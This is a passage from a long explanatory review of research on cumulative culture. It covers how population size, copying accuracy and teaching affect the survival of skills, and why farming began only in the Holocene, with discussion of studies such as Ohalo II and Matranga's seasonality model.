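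Collard's team had already considered contact and dismissed it, arguing that their study of farmers and herders also used plain head counts yet found an effect. But the two sets of head counts are not comparable. The hunter-gatherer figures are often for local bands or villages within a larger people. The farming sample includes Korea, Rwanda and Vietnam, as well as islands such as Okinawa and Tikopia, and these are much closer to populations that share knowledge mainly among themselves.

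The two sides also disagree about how much of people's knowledge in small societies comes from their parents, and whether those who learn from others usually choose the most skilled. Henrich and colleagues cite a study by Robert Aunger in the Congo Basin, where people said they had learned their food taboos from their parents. Aunger found that the taboos of parents and their grown children did not match, because the children had changed theirs after the age of 20 under the influence of people outside the family. Surveys that rely only on people's own accounts of who taught them may therefore overstate the role of parents.

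Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence from language, which neighbors borrow less readily than tools. In Polynesia, larger populations gain words faster and smaller ones lose them faster. In another case, Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. Bell estimated from the spread of their skill that the technique could easily be lost if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost it after European contact, and weavers had to work it out again from a tattered piece in a museum.

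The criticisms of the hunter-gatherer studies are convincing. They mean that nobody has yet properly tested the population hypothesis on hunter-gatherers, so those studies do not support it either. The criticisms also make the hypothesis harder to test, because a supporter can attribute almost any small group's large toolkit to unrecorded contact with other groups.

### Which people to count

Henrich and colleagues call the people who share information the "effective cultural population size". Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, reply that this is closer to what biologists call a breeding population. Effective size also depends on how evenly people pass on what they know. In a population of constant size,

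effective size = (N − 1) ÷ σ²

where N is the number of people and σ² is the variance in how many learners each person influences. If 1,000 learners each choose a teacher at random from 1,000 people, the variance is about 1 and the effective size is about 1,000. If they all learn from the same ten people, the variance is about 100 and the effective size is about ten. A single village can therefore have a different effective size for each skill.

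Past disasters matter too. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that fell to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size over that time is

10 ÷ (1/10 + 9/1,000) ≈ 92

If one learner in ten invents a new design, this population should have about 41 designs at any one time, while a steady population of 500 should have 223. A researcher who relied on head counts would expect this population to have more designs than the steady one.

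This is a good reason to distrust head counts, but effective size does not settle the argument about toolkits. It measures random change, so it predicts how many equally good designs a population keeps rather than how difficult its tools are to make. In Henrich's model everyone copies the best person, so the effective size is always one, yet a population of 4,000 maintains harder skills than a population of 1,000. Deffner and colleagues also found that a little contact between groups produced high diversity whatever the effective size.

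Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, show that even rare contact could greatly obscure the link between population size and toolkit size. In their model, an isolated group of 200 people keeps about 40 tools. The same group keeps about 135 if at most a few migrants every thousand time steps connect it to a group of 400. An isolated group would need 367 people to keep that many. The larger group lacks about 55 of the smaller group's tools, so an ethnographer might not suspect any contact.

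The model's effect sizes are unrealistic. The number of tools rises with the square of the population, so an isolated population ten times as large would have a hundred times as many tools. In the Pacific, isolated populations ten times as large had about twice as many. Still, even if the population theory is correct, comparing population sizes could miss the effect.

Mobility is a further complication, because people who travel light may also meet more strangers. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* describes a proposal that encounters depend on density multiplied by mobility. Among recent hunter-gatherers, mobility seems to rise as density falls, so that encounters vary with the square root of density. At one hundredth of the density, people would then have a tenth of the encounters. The paper calls the evidence for this relatively weak. In simulations of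 Central African hunter-gatherers, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* likewise finds that exchange between distant camps could preserve complex skills at low density, as long as people adopted skills from afar at least as fast as they lost them.

### From recent societies to the Pleistocene

The Pacific islanders and the farmers give the best evidence for an effect of population, but they are poor stand-ins for people of 200,000 years ago. They lived in settled communities and grew much of their food. Every society in these samples had also inherited inventions that took people hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate. Comparing these societies can show how many inventions a population of a given size keeps in use, but not how long it would take to develop them.

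Recent and ancient toolkits are also measured differently. Oswalt's method counts the parts of complete tools, including those made of wood, fiber or feathers, but most Pleistocene sites preserve only the stone. Paige's scores for ancient tools count the steps in working stone, so nobody can place a Middle Stone Age toolkit on the same scale as one from Tonga or Manus.

Some archaeologists have applied the theory to the end of the Pleistocene, when people in northern Europe seem to have stopped using the bow and arrow for a time. Lundström, Peters and Riede (2020), in *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia*, estimate that only about 430 people (range 201 to 662) lived in southern Scandinavia between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago. They suggest that such low numbers contributed to the loss of skills. But they got that figure by mapping clusters of sites,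 working out how many groups the area held and multiplying by the size of recent hunter-gatherer groups. They warn that colonial history may have distorted the ethnographic records of population density.

Archaeologists can estimate the risk of food shortage from ancient climates without having to estimate population size. That risk could explain why people in ice-age Europe made more elaborate gear than people in the tropics, even if the two groups were equal in ability and number. But Neanderthals also lived through cold periods in Europe, and they left far fewer shaped bone tools than the people who replaced them.

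## Experiments on copying, teaching and accumulation

In Henrich's model, better copying or teaching lets a group of the same size keep harder skills. Early technology may therefore have depended more on how well people passed on skills than on how many people there were.

### Small errors in long sequences

Suppose a tool takes ten steps to make, and a learner who gets any step wrong fails to acquire the skill. The chance of learning all ten steps depends heavily on the accuracy of each:

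- 90 percent accuracy per step: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent
- 99 percent accuracy per step: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

If each toolmaker trains one apprentice, the skill is passed on before it disappears about 0.5 times on average in the first case and about 9.5 times in the second. People can improve a technique only if it lasts long enough for someone to work on it, which is the ratchet effect in its simplest form.

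More apprentices can make up for poor copying. At 90 percent accuracy, a toolmaker with five apprentices has an 88 percent chance of training at least one successfully. Learners can also notice a mistake when the tool fails, and try again. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that copying combined with trial and error may be more robust than precise imitation, because real conditions vary.

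In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) confirmed an earlier finding that the lifetime of a cultural trait rises exponentially with copying accuracy. They then simulated groups that started with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, a group invented a simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss, which stood in for copying accuracy, accounted for 75 percent of the variation in how rich the culture became. In separate tests, the rate of combination accounted for 30 percent, and invention from scratch had no significant effect.

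In Lewis and Laland's model, culture built up only when losses made up no more than about half of all events. That threshold is mostly arithmetic, since a group that loses traits more often than it gains them cannot accumulate many. The rate of loss depends on more than copying accuracy, because a trait can also disappear when the few people who know it die. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that nobody has measured typical copying accuracy in different species, so the model cannot show when hominins began copying accurately enough for culture to build up.

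*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a model with a much stricter threshold. When its simulated animals already learned from one another, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions only if copying was more than 85 percent accurate. When most of the animals began by learning alone, copying had to be nearly 100 percent accurate. According to the paper, the model's assumptions may exaggerate the effect, but the result suggests one reason cumulative culture is so rare among animals.

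### A puzzle box for children, chimpanzees and monkeys

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The children won stickers, and the chimpanzees and capuchins won carrot, apple and grapes.

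| Group | Number tested | Hours with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 | 2 | 0 |

In four more chimpanzee groups, the team trained one female to solve all three stages in front of the others. This did little to improve the others' results.

The children taught each other 23 times, always in words, such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 rewards. The chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. Children who received more instruction or more gifts, or who matched what they saw others do, got further. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity together.

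The difference between the species is striking, but the correlations among the children are weaker evidence of its cause. A child who spent longer at the box would have had more practice as well as more chances to receive advice. Children who had more rewards taken from them also got further, and that correlation (0.8) was stronger than the one for instruction (0.6). Losing stickers is very unlikely to have helped them solve the puzzle, so the best solvers probably just had more stickers to take.

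The experiment also did not include a test of children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children could reach the final stage without help. Dean and Kendal, who led the original study, were co-authors. Reindl and colleagues concluded that the box tests whether a group can build on earlier steps, but not whether it can produce something that no individual could produce alone.

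In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said she did not think the data ruled out cumulative culture in chimpanzees altogether, because they take longer to invent a new behavior and need to see it more often.

### The zone of latent solutions

The children could solve the puzzle box alone, so it lay within what Claudio Tennie, another co-author of the 2020 study, calls their "zone of latent solutions". Researchers find the limits of this zone by giving individuals the materials for a task but nobody to copy. If they solve it anyway, the solution is not evidence of cumulative culture, even if individuals elsewhere learn it from others.

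Young children do not easily get beyond this zone by themselves. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds, each learning from the one before, found no way of carrying rice that was more efficient than those found by children working alone. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that four- to six-year-olds could nevertheless copy an advanced tower design that they could not have invented, even without watching anyone build it.

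Tennie and the psychologist Michael Tomasello argue that cumulative culture depends on very accurate copying, which requires a specific, late-evolved ability to imitate actions. If so, the fact that Acheulean tools changed so slowly would mean that their makers had only a rudimentary form of this ability. The tower experiment weakens the argument somewhat, because the children had no actions to imitate.

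### Were handaxes partly inherited?

Most archaeologists assume that people learned to make handaxes from one another. In *The Acheulean handaxe*, Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) propose that genes partly controlled the shape, much as they control some complex behavior in birds. Krist Vaesen and Mark Collard, who co-wrote the paper, also dispute the link between population size and tools.

Handaxes kept the same general form for well over a million years, from southern Africa to England and China. Corbey and colleagues argue that cultural traditions in small, scattered groups should have drifted apart. In experiments, people who copy an object typically get it wrong by 3 to 5 percent, without noticing, and the errors build up. If each copy differs at random from the last by 3 percent, the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of copies:

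- after 100 copies: 3 percent × 10 = 30 percent
- after 10,000 copies: a factor of about 20

Handaxes did not drift that far, and one study found that their sizes varied less than copying error alone would predict. Something must have limited the errors, but it need not have been genes. A toolmaker who cannot see a 3 percent error will still notice when a handaxe has become too big to hold, and will make the next one smaller. Corbey and colleagues reply that copying error would still have produced substantial variation, no matter how closely the shape was tied to a use. Their argument holds only for errors too small to make the tool worse.

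Other researchers explain the uniformity of handaxes by unusually faithful imitation. They can also point to gradual change, since later handaxes were generally smaller, thinner and more standardized, though slow genetic evolution might produce the same trend. Sterelny and Hiscock stress that cobbles vary too much in shape and in how they break for anyone to make a handaxe by repeating a fixed series of movements. This counts against both a rigid inherited routine and exact imitation, but toolmakers could still have combined an inherited preference for a certain shape with a learned technique.

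The question remains open, but it matters less for the delay after 300 ka than for the much longer period before that date. By the time of the first *Homo sapiens* fossils, toolmaking already involved more steps than the baselines for what can be learned without cumulative culture.

### Teaching people to strike flakes

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested how well a basic Oldowan skill, striking sharp flakes from a stone, passed along chains of modern adults. The 184 participants learned in one of five ways:

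1. working out the method without watching anyone;
2. watching a toolmaker who did not teach;
3. receiving simple teaching by demonstration;
4. receiving teaching with gestures;
5. receiving teaching with gestures and speech.

Teaching improved the results on six measures, and language improved them most. Watching alone did not help. Morgan and colleagues suggest that poor copying was part of the reason the Oldowan changed little for 700,000 years, and that the Acheulean may have required teaching or a simple form of language. Their explanation is nearly the opposite of the proposal that genes shaped the handaxe, though both start from the difficulty of passing on a skill accurately by watching alone.

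The evidence for speech in particular is less secure. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* points out that each condition had only six to eight trials in which a trained tutor taught an apprentice, and that full language did not do significantly better. In a similar experiment reported in *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) gave 30 novices identically shaped blanks and taught them by demonstration, gesture or speech. They too interpret their results as supporting a link between toolmaking and the origins of language. The benefit of teaching probably depends on the task. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023) mentions evidence that people needed direct teaching to learn complex knots but not simple ones.

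All these participants had grown up with language, and most had probably spent years in school. Those told not to speak could still think in words, so the silent conditions may overestimate what a hominin without language could have learned. However, a child in a toolmaking community could watch and practice for years, so a laboratory session may underestimate how much people can learn without teaching. The experiments show that speech can help modern adults learn quickly, but not whether toolmakers 300,000 years ago could speak or how good their memories were.

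*Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies* compared German children with BaYaka and Bandongo children from the Congo Basin. On two problem-solving tasks, children in all three societies stuck more closely to a strategy they had been shown than to one they had found themselves. On two navigation tasks, only the German children did. Since the effects of social learning can differ between societies today, results from students at one university may not apply to people in general, let alone to extinct hominins.

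### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments on group size have produced conflicting results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they built a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, made improvements more often and were more likely to keep making both tools.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2014. They asked people to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then pass on what they had learned. Over ten "generations", skill built up when each learner could learn from five predecessors, but not when each had only one.

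In a 2010 experiment with paper airplanes, by contrast, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no benefit when newcomers could learn from more of the previous builders. Nicolas Fay, Caldwell and colleagues tested the idea again in 2019 with 543 people, who saw planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only for those who saw one predecessor's planes. The others had access to better planes, but may have had too much to remember and struggled to pick the best design to copy.

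Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A person can work out a decent paper airplane alone by trial and error, so losing a design does little harm. A fishing net that takes many steps to make is harder to rediscover, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who remembers how to make it. This explanation fits Henrich's model, in which population size limits hard skills more than easy ones, but it was devised after the results were known. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, cites evidence that larger or partly connected groups are more likely to accumulate culture. However, none of the groups described here had more than 16 people, and Henrich's thresholds for hard skills are in the hundreds or thousands.

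### How forager children learn

Sterelny and Hiscock reject the idea that cumulative culture could not begin without a special ability to copy. Many skills that foragers need are not sequences of movements. Tracking depends on reading signs, and managing a fire depends largely on choosing fuel and a good site. Even children who seem to imitate exactly may be copying the goal of each step. In one well-known experiment, an adult bent down and switched on a lamp with their forehead, but some children lifted the lamp to their own heads instead.

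Studies of living foragers show how children can learn without formal lessons. The children have long periods for play, handle adults' tools when nobody is using them, and pick up the same information from many people. Sterelny and Hiscock cite an estimate that a typical forager sees hundreds of others make tools over a lifetime. Because learners have so many chances to fill in what one teacher left out, each act of copying need not be very accurate.

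Children can spend years practicing only if adults find enough food to support them and have tools to spare when some get broken. If only a few people could make a new tool, or the material came from far away, children would have had little chance to experiment with it. The group could then lose the skill after a few deaths or departures. This could help explain why some Middle Stone Age innovations disappeared, but archaeologists have no direct record of how much time children had to play in that period.

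Teaching may also be more a result of complex culture than a cause of it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that adults in many hunter-gatherer societies teach mainly by letting children watch them, sometimes slowing their movements. Explicit instruction is more common among herders, and compulsory schooling spread after industrialization. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly argues that the foraging way of life came first and that its wide social networks then favored accurate copying and teaching.

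These accounts do not show that ancient children learned as well as living ones, because forager children today inherit fully modern brains and languages as well as their elders' knowledge. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that the ability to combine information from many sources improved during human evolution, and deny only that there was a sharp threshold.

### A timeline for teaching

Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to date changes in how people taught one another. They listed 103 practices, from using a stone hammer to writing number symbols, and the date when each became well established. For each practice, they scored from 0 to 4 each of 19 ways of passing it on. Among the ways a teacher might interact with a learner, they gave the top score to the simplest one that would be enough to pass on the practice.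 They based the scores on experiments, ethnography and their own judgment, and changed 12 percent of them after consulting specialists.

On this scheme, deliberately helpful demonstration was the main teaching method from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago. Demonstration with explanation then became more important and was dominant from roughly 300,000 years ago. After about 75,000 years ago, learners increasingly had to master separate skills that they could combine in different ways. Making a poisoned arrow, for example, requires knowledge of shafts, glue and plants.

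Colagè and d'Errico call the period between 200 and 100 ka a "crucial tipping point" for the emergence of modern language. But they find no abrupt change in teaching, and they think the gradual pattern is incompatible with a single biological change behind modern thought. In a follow-up described in the University of Bordeaux's *When Culture Broke Free from Climate* (2026), they and Lloyd Courtenay argue that climate influenced how people learned until culture took over.

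The scores are estimates of what a practice would require, not observations of anyone teaching it. Later practices tend to be more complicated, and complicated practices need more explanation, so the timeline partly repeats the rise in complexity that archaeologists already knew about. The timeline also depends on which practices were chosen. Eight of the 103 are kinds of art that the list dates to between 45 and 35 ka, which gives ice-age art considerable weight in the most recent period.

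The team found no link between a practice's age and how well it survives, which somewhat eases the concern about preservation bias. But the test could include only practices that archaeologists know about.

If the tipping point is real, people could explain complicated skills effectively by 100,000 years ago. Better teaching could help explain the beads and engravings that became more common around that time. It would not explain the later losses in southern Africa, or why nobody farmed for another 90,000 years.

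## Why farming began only in the Holocene

People painted caves, sewed fitted clothing and crossed open sea tens of thousands of years before the first known farms. Then people in at least seven regions began growing crops within about 7,000 years of one another. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) lists the seven regions in the table below.

| Region | Early crops | Approximate start (years ago) |
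|---|---|---|
| Western Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas | 11,500–10,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, then maize | 10,000 |
| Southern China | Rice | 9,000–8,000 |
| Northern China | Millet | 8,500 or earlier |
| Andes | Potatoes, quinoa | 7,000–5,000 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, squash, goosefoot | 6,000–4,500 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 |

The dates are rough, partly because a region's first crop can be much older than its first full-time farmers. In Mexico, people grew squash for about 4,000 years before they lived mainly by farming. New Guinea may be an eighth region. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* counts it, but the early evidence is mostly ditches that people may have dug to water taro.

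Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene*, give two reasons to think farming began independently in the seven regions. Each region started with its own plants, and none had farming neighbors at the time. In eastern North America, for example, Mexican maize arrived about 4,000 years after people there began growing local plants.

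### The climate hypothesis

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the Pleistocene but mandatory during the Holocene. In their view, the last ice age ruled out farming because the climate was unstable and dry and the air was low in carbon dioxide.

Their main evidence for instability comes from the Greenland ice sheet, which builds up in yearly layers. The mix of heavy and light oxygen atoms in a layer indicates how warm it was when the snow fell, and the amount of calcium indicates how much dust was in the air, a sign of dry land elsewhere. During the last ice age, temperatures in Greenland often rose or fell sharply within a few decades. Sediments from warmer regions show similar swings. Off the coast of California, sea temperature varied by about 8°C between 60 and 18 ka, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

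Such swings would have hurt farmers in two ways, the first of which was harvest failure. Bad weather alone destroys roughly a tenth of a typical country's crops today, and droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can feed a village through the winter but not through several bad years in a row. Foragers can switch to whichever plants are doing well, while farmers have already put their labor into a few crops.

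The second problem was that people need a long time to develop a way of life based on plants. They have to find a balanced diet with less meat, reorganize the year's work and change who does what. In one of the fastest known cases, in the Zagros Mountains of western Asia, people took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary foraging to village farming. Ice-age climates usually changed sooner than that. The hypothesis therefore holds only if culture changes too slowly to produce farming between one climate swing and the next but quickly enough to produce it in the Holocene.

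Plants build themselves from carbon dioxide, which was scarcer during the ice age. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show a concentration of about 180 to 190 parts per million in the coldest periods, compared with 250 to 270 early in the Holocene. In 1995 the plant physiologist Rowan Sage estimated that a rise from 200 to 270 would increase the growth of plants such as wheat by 25 to 50 percent. When carbon dioxide is scarce, leaves also need more pores to take it in. They lose water through these pores, so ice-age plants suffered more from the dry air.

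Low carbon dioxide does little to explain why nobody grew maize, millet or sorghum earlier. These plants concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves, so low levels limit their growth much less than that of other crops. They were among the first crops in three of the seven regions.

Richerson and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three conditions mattered most, but they point to a partial test. The Natufians, foragers of the Levant, settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. During the Younger Dryas, from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago, cold, unstable conditions returned and many Natufians became more mobile again. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so a fall in carbon dioxide cannot have caused this change. But the Younger Dryas was dry as well as cold and unstable, so the effect of instability cannot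 be separated from the effects of cold and dryness.

Other archaeologists draw the opposite conclusion, that the hardship of the Younger Dryas drove people to start planting. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar downturns earlier in the ice age led nobody to farm. The University of Oxford's *New doubts on whether early humans were forced to start farming* reports a study that also raises doubts about whether a variable climate drove people in New Guinea to farm.

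The second half of the argument is that farming becomes compulsory in the long run. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so they tend to displace neighboring foragers or pressure them into farming too. This explains well how farming spread, but the long-run claim is hard to test. People in California and much of Australia had still not taken up farming when Europeans arrived, and a defender of the hypothesis can always call them slow cases.

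### Ohalo II

In 1989, drought and pumping lowered the Sea of Galilee and exposed a camp that the lake had covered for about 23,000 years. The camp, Ohalo II, dates from the coldest part of the last ice age. Fire had charred the plant remains, and mud under the lake had kept out oxygen, so excavators recovered about 150,000 seeds and fruits from more than 140 species.

The residents lived there all year in brush huts and ground wild wheat and barley on a stone slab. Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, argue that they also sowed some of it, on four grounds:

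- Wild cereals were plentiful.
- About a tenth of the seeds belong to 13 species that are now weeds.
- Flint blades have a polish like that produced by cutting half-ripe cereal stems.
- Many cereal ears had broken apart in the way that domesticated ones do.

A ripe ear of wild wheat or barley falls apart by itself and leaves smooth scars where the segments separate, while a domesticated ear holds together until someone threshes it, which leaves rough scars. Archaeologists usually take more than 10 percent rough scars as a sign of domestication. At Ohalo II, 36 percent of 320 barley segments and 25 percent of 148 wheat segments had rough scars.

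Snir and colleagues still classify the cereals as wild. In field trials, ears cut before they were ripe left smooth scars once they had dried, which counts against early harvesting as a simpler explanation for the rough scars. The rough scars could still be misleading if people at Ohalo II broke up the ears while they were green.

The weeds are weaker evidence. Weide, Hodgson, Leschner and their colleagues surveyed wild cereal stands in the southern Levant and found that the plants archaeologists use as signs of early fields grow there too. Their criticism applies mainly to studies that identified weeds only to the genus, whereas Snir's team identified most of theirs to the species. Three-quarters of the weed seeds at Ohalo II come from corn cleavers, a plant that rarely grows outside fields in the region today but might once have grown on the trampled ground around the huts.

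If the residents did plant cereals, small-scale cultivation was possible even in some of the worst conditions of the ice age. The climate hypothesis would then have to be narrowed to the claim that the climate kept people from depending on crops. Snir and colleagues found no sign that cultivation continued after Ohalo II, although few sites from the following millennia have well-preserved plants.

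The biological changes of domestication would not have required a long period of stable climate. Snir and colleagues cite estimates that a cereal can lose its natural tendency to shed ripe seed in a few dozen generations, or a few decades if it is sown every year. Mild spells in the ice age often lasted for centuries. The change in people's diets and customs must have taken longer, as Richerson and colleagues assume.

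### From wild harvests to tilled fields

Recent studies suggest that people in western Asia began farming more slowly than archaeologists used to think. In 2026 a team at the University of Haifa reported on 158 Natufian sickle blades, all with wear consistent with harvesting grain. According to JNS's *Israeli researchers find evidence of grain cultivation 15,000 years ago*, the team thinks the Natufians may have saved and sown some of the seed. The wear is evidence only that they cut cereals. The team infers sowing because cutting ears before they drop their seed would leave less to grow the next year.

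Even the first villages of the Holocene may not have had fields. The University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic* describes later work led by Weide, which compared the plants of tilled fields with those of untouched grassland. Based on that comparison, it appears that villagers in western Asia gathered wild cereals from grassland for more than 1,000 years before they tilled the soil.

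Archaeologists had also treated the larger grains at these villages as a sign that people were already breeding cereals. Jade Whitlam, Cheryl Makarewicz and colleagues tested this in *Developmental plasticity and genetic selection shaped cereal evolution in the Early Holocene*, using barley and emmer wheat from two sites in Jordan. The plants were wild in form, and the weeds among them came from ground that people had hardly disturbed. Carbon in the grains records growing conditions, and Steffen reports in *Early Farmers' Larger Grains May Reflect Rainfall, Not Genetic Selection* that the larger grains had probably just received more rain.

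This fits the climate hypothesis, since it shows that wild cereals produced bigger grains in good conditions before anyone had bred them. But the grains all date from the Holocene, so they do not show how much worse ice-age harvests were.

Another study weakens the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a warmer climate spread the ancestors of crops to where people lived. The University of Copenhagen's *New study maps where wheat, barley and rye grew* (2026) describes a reconstruction of the ancient ranges of 65 plants. Many ancestors of today's crops coped well with cold and dry conditions and did not necessarily spread when the climate improved. However, the maps show only where a plant could have grown, not whether a farmer could rely on it to yield enough the next year.

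### The last interglacial

The last interglacial, the warm period from about 130 to 115 ka, is the hardest test for any climate explanation of why farming began when it did. Carbon dioxide levels were similar to or higher than those of the early Holocene, and parts of the world were warmer than today. *Homo sapiens* lived across much of Africa and had reached the Levant, where wheat and barley grow wild, but nobody has found any sign that they farmed.

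Richerson and colleagues replied in 2001 that people at that time were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of farming. Later evidence weakens the claim about cognition. The shell beads from Morocco are older than the warm period. The split between southern Africans and everyone else is also older, which suggests that their common ancestors could already have learned to farm.

The part about culture is more plausible. Natufians had sickles, mortars and a long familiarity with wild grain, and no site from the last interglacial has a comparable set of plant-processing tools. But this reply does not explain the longer delay, because *Homo sapiens* had already existed for about 170,000 years by the last interglacial without developing those tools. It also changes the climate hypothesis, because if people lacked the skills at 120 ka, the ice age that followed cannot be the whole reason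 they did not farm until the Holocene.

An unstable climate is a weak explanation for the absence of farming in the last interglacial. Antarctic ice does show a short, sharp peak of warmth instead of the long plateau of the Holocene, and the Greenland core that Richerson and colleagues used suggested large swings. But ice movement had disturbed that core's deepest layers, and a neighboring core did not match it. In 2004 the North Greenland Ice Core Project reported a better-preserved core that reached back to about 123 ka and indicated a stable climate. Some European records also suggest about 10,000 stable years, from 127 to 117 ka.

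Small populations are another possible explanation, but populations grow too fast for a simple shortage of people to last 10,000 years. Where people lived may matter more. Of the seven regions in the table, only sub-Saharan Africa and a corner of western Asia were home to *Homo sapiens* for most of the last interglacial, so farming had far fewer separate chances to begin. In the Holocene, people in sub-Saharan Africa took more than 6,000 years to domesticate sorghum, even though they started with bows, fine stone tools and pottery. If their ancestors in the last interglacial had needed twice as long, more than 13,000 years, the roughly 10,000 years of stable climate would have ended before they finished.

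That makes the absence of farming at 120 ka less surprising, but the argument relies on a single warm period in two regions. Earlier warm periods add little evidence because *Homo sapiens* was either absent or had only recently evolved.

### Population pressure

An older theory holds that the number of people rose slowly through the Pleistocene until wild food ran short and they had to farm. Richerson and colleagues tested its timing with a standard equation for population growth:

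growth per year = r × N × (1 − N ÷ K)

Here N is the number of people, K is the number the land can support, and r is the annual growth rate when food is plentiful. If r is 1 percent, a population that starts at 1 percent of K reaches 99 percent of K in about 920 years. A population that starts with only 10,000 people in the entire Old World takes about 1,400 years.

People would therefore have felt population pressure within a millennium or two of reaching a new region, not after 30,000 years. Actual growth was certainly slower because famine and disease repeatedly reduced numbers, but a population limited in that way is already under pressure. The calculation rules out a slow build-up of pressure as the explanation for when farming began, though hunger may still have given people a reason to plant.

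*How the extinction of ice age mammals*, in The Conversation, attributes the shortage to the loss of mammoths and other large game. This would explain why hunters turned to plants around that time. But people in Africa also took up farming, even though the continent kept most of its large animals.

### Seasons and storage

Matranga attributes the start of farming to greater differences between the seasons. Around 12,000 years ago, slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit had made the gap between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. People who faced a yearly lean season began to store food, and they settled beside their granaries because they could not move them. Once they lived beside stored seed, they could start growing crops with little further change to how they lived.

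In Matranga's model, a band can spend the year on a hill or move down to a valley for the winter. The hill yields 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley yields nothing in summer and γ more than the hill in winter. A band that moves gets the best of each place but cannot store food. A band that settles on the hill can spread its food evenly and eats 1 unit in each season. People in the model dislike uneven meals, and they prefer to settle when

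(1 + σ) × (1 − σ + γ) < 1

With γ at 0.2 and σ at 0.5, a band does better by moving. If σ rises to 0.6, a mobile band eats 1.6 units in summer and 0.6 in winter, and it would do better to settle, even though it would then eat 2 units a year instead of 2.2.

That result could explain why early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them. Skeletons also preserve Harris lines, layers left in growing bones when a child recovers from a period of starvation. In the Ohio Valley, the average fell from 11 lines in foragers to four in farmers, while height fell by about three centimeters. The average number of lines fell in five of the seven places Matranga cites.

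The statistical evidence is suggestive. Using a simulation of past climates, Matranga found that places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger took up farming about 1,500 years earlier and were several times more likely to invent it in a given 500-year period. But the analysis of invention relies on seven cases, and the link was no longer significant when Matranga left out places that never took up farming. The order of events fits the theory in western Asia, northern China and the Sahel, where people settled and stored food before they farmed, but in Mexico people grew crops before they settled.

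Ohalo II fits this account poorly, because its residents lived in one place all year at a time when, by Matranga's figures, seasons were mild. The last interglacial is a bigger problem. The Earth's orbit was more elongated then, and northern seasons around 127,000 years ago were even stronger than those of 12,000 years ago, yet farming did not begin. Matranga claims only that the seasons were unprecedented in the past 50,000 years, which excludes the last interglacial but does not explain why people didn't farm then.

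### Property

Foragers are usually expected to share the meat they bring home. Someone who spends months clearing and tending a plot would gain little if everyone else could help themselves to the harvest. In 2013 the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued that farming therefore needed a new custom of private property. But such a custom makes little sense for foragers, because wild game and scattered berries are hard to fence off. Farming and private property were each of little use without the other, which would make both rare.

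In Bowles and Choi's simulations, farming and private property occasionally arose together, and groups that had both then spread. This explains why farming might not begin even when the climate allowed it and people knew how plants grow. The explanation is harder to support with archaeological finds, because rules about sharing leave few traces. Such a rare accident could also as easily have happened at 40 ka, so Bowles and Choi rely on the calmer Holocene climate to explain the timing.

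### What near-simultaneous starts imply

If the seven starts had fallen at random within the past 50,000 years, the chance that all of them would fall in the 11,700 years of the Holocene is

(11,700 ÷ 50,000)⁷ ≈ 1 in 26,000

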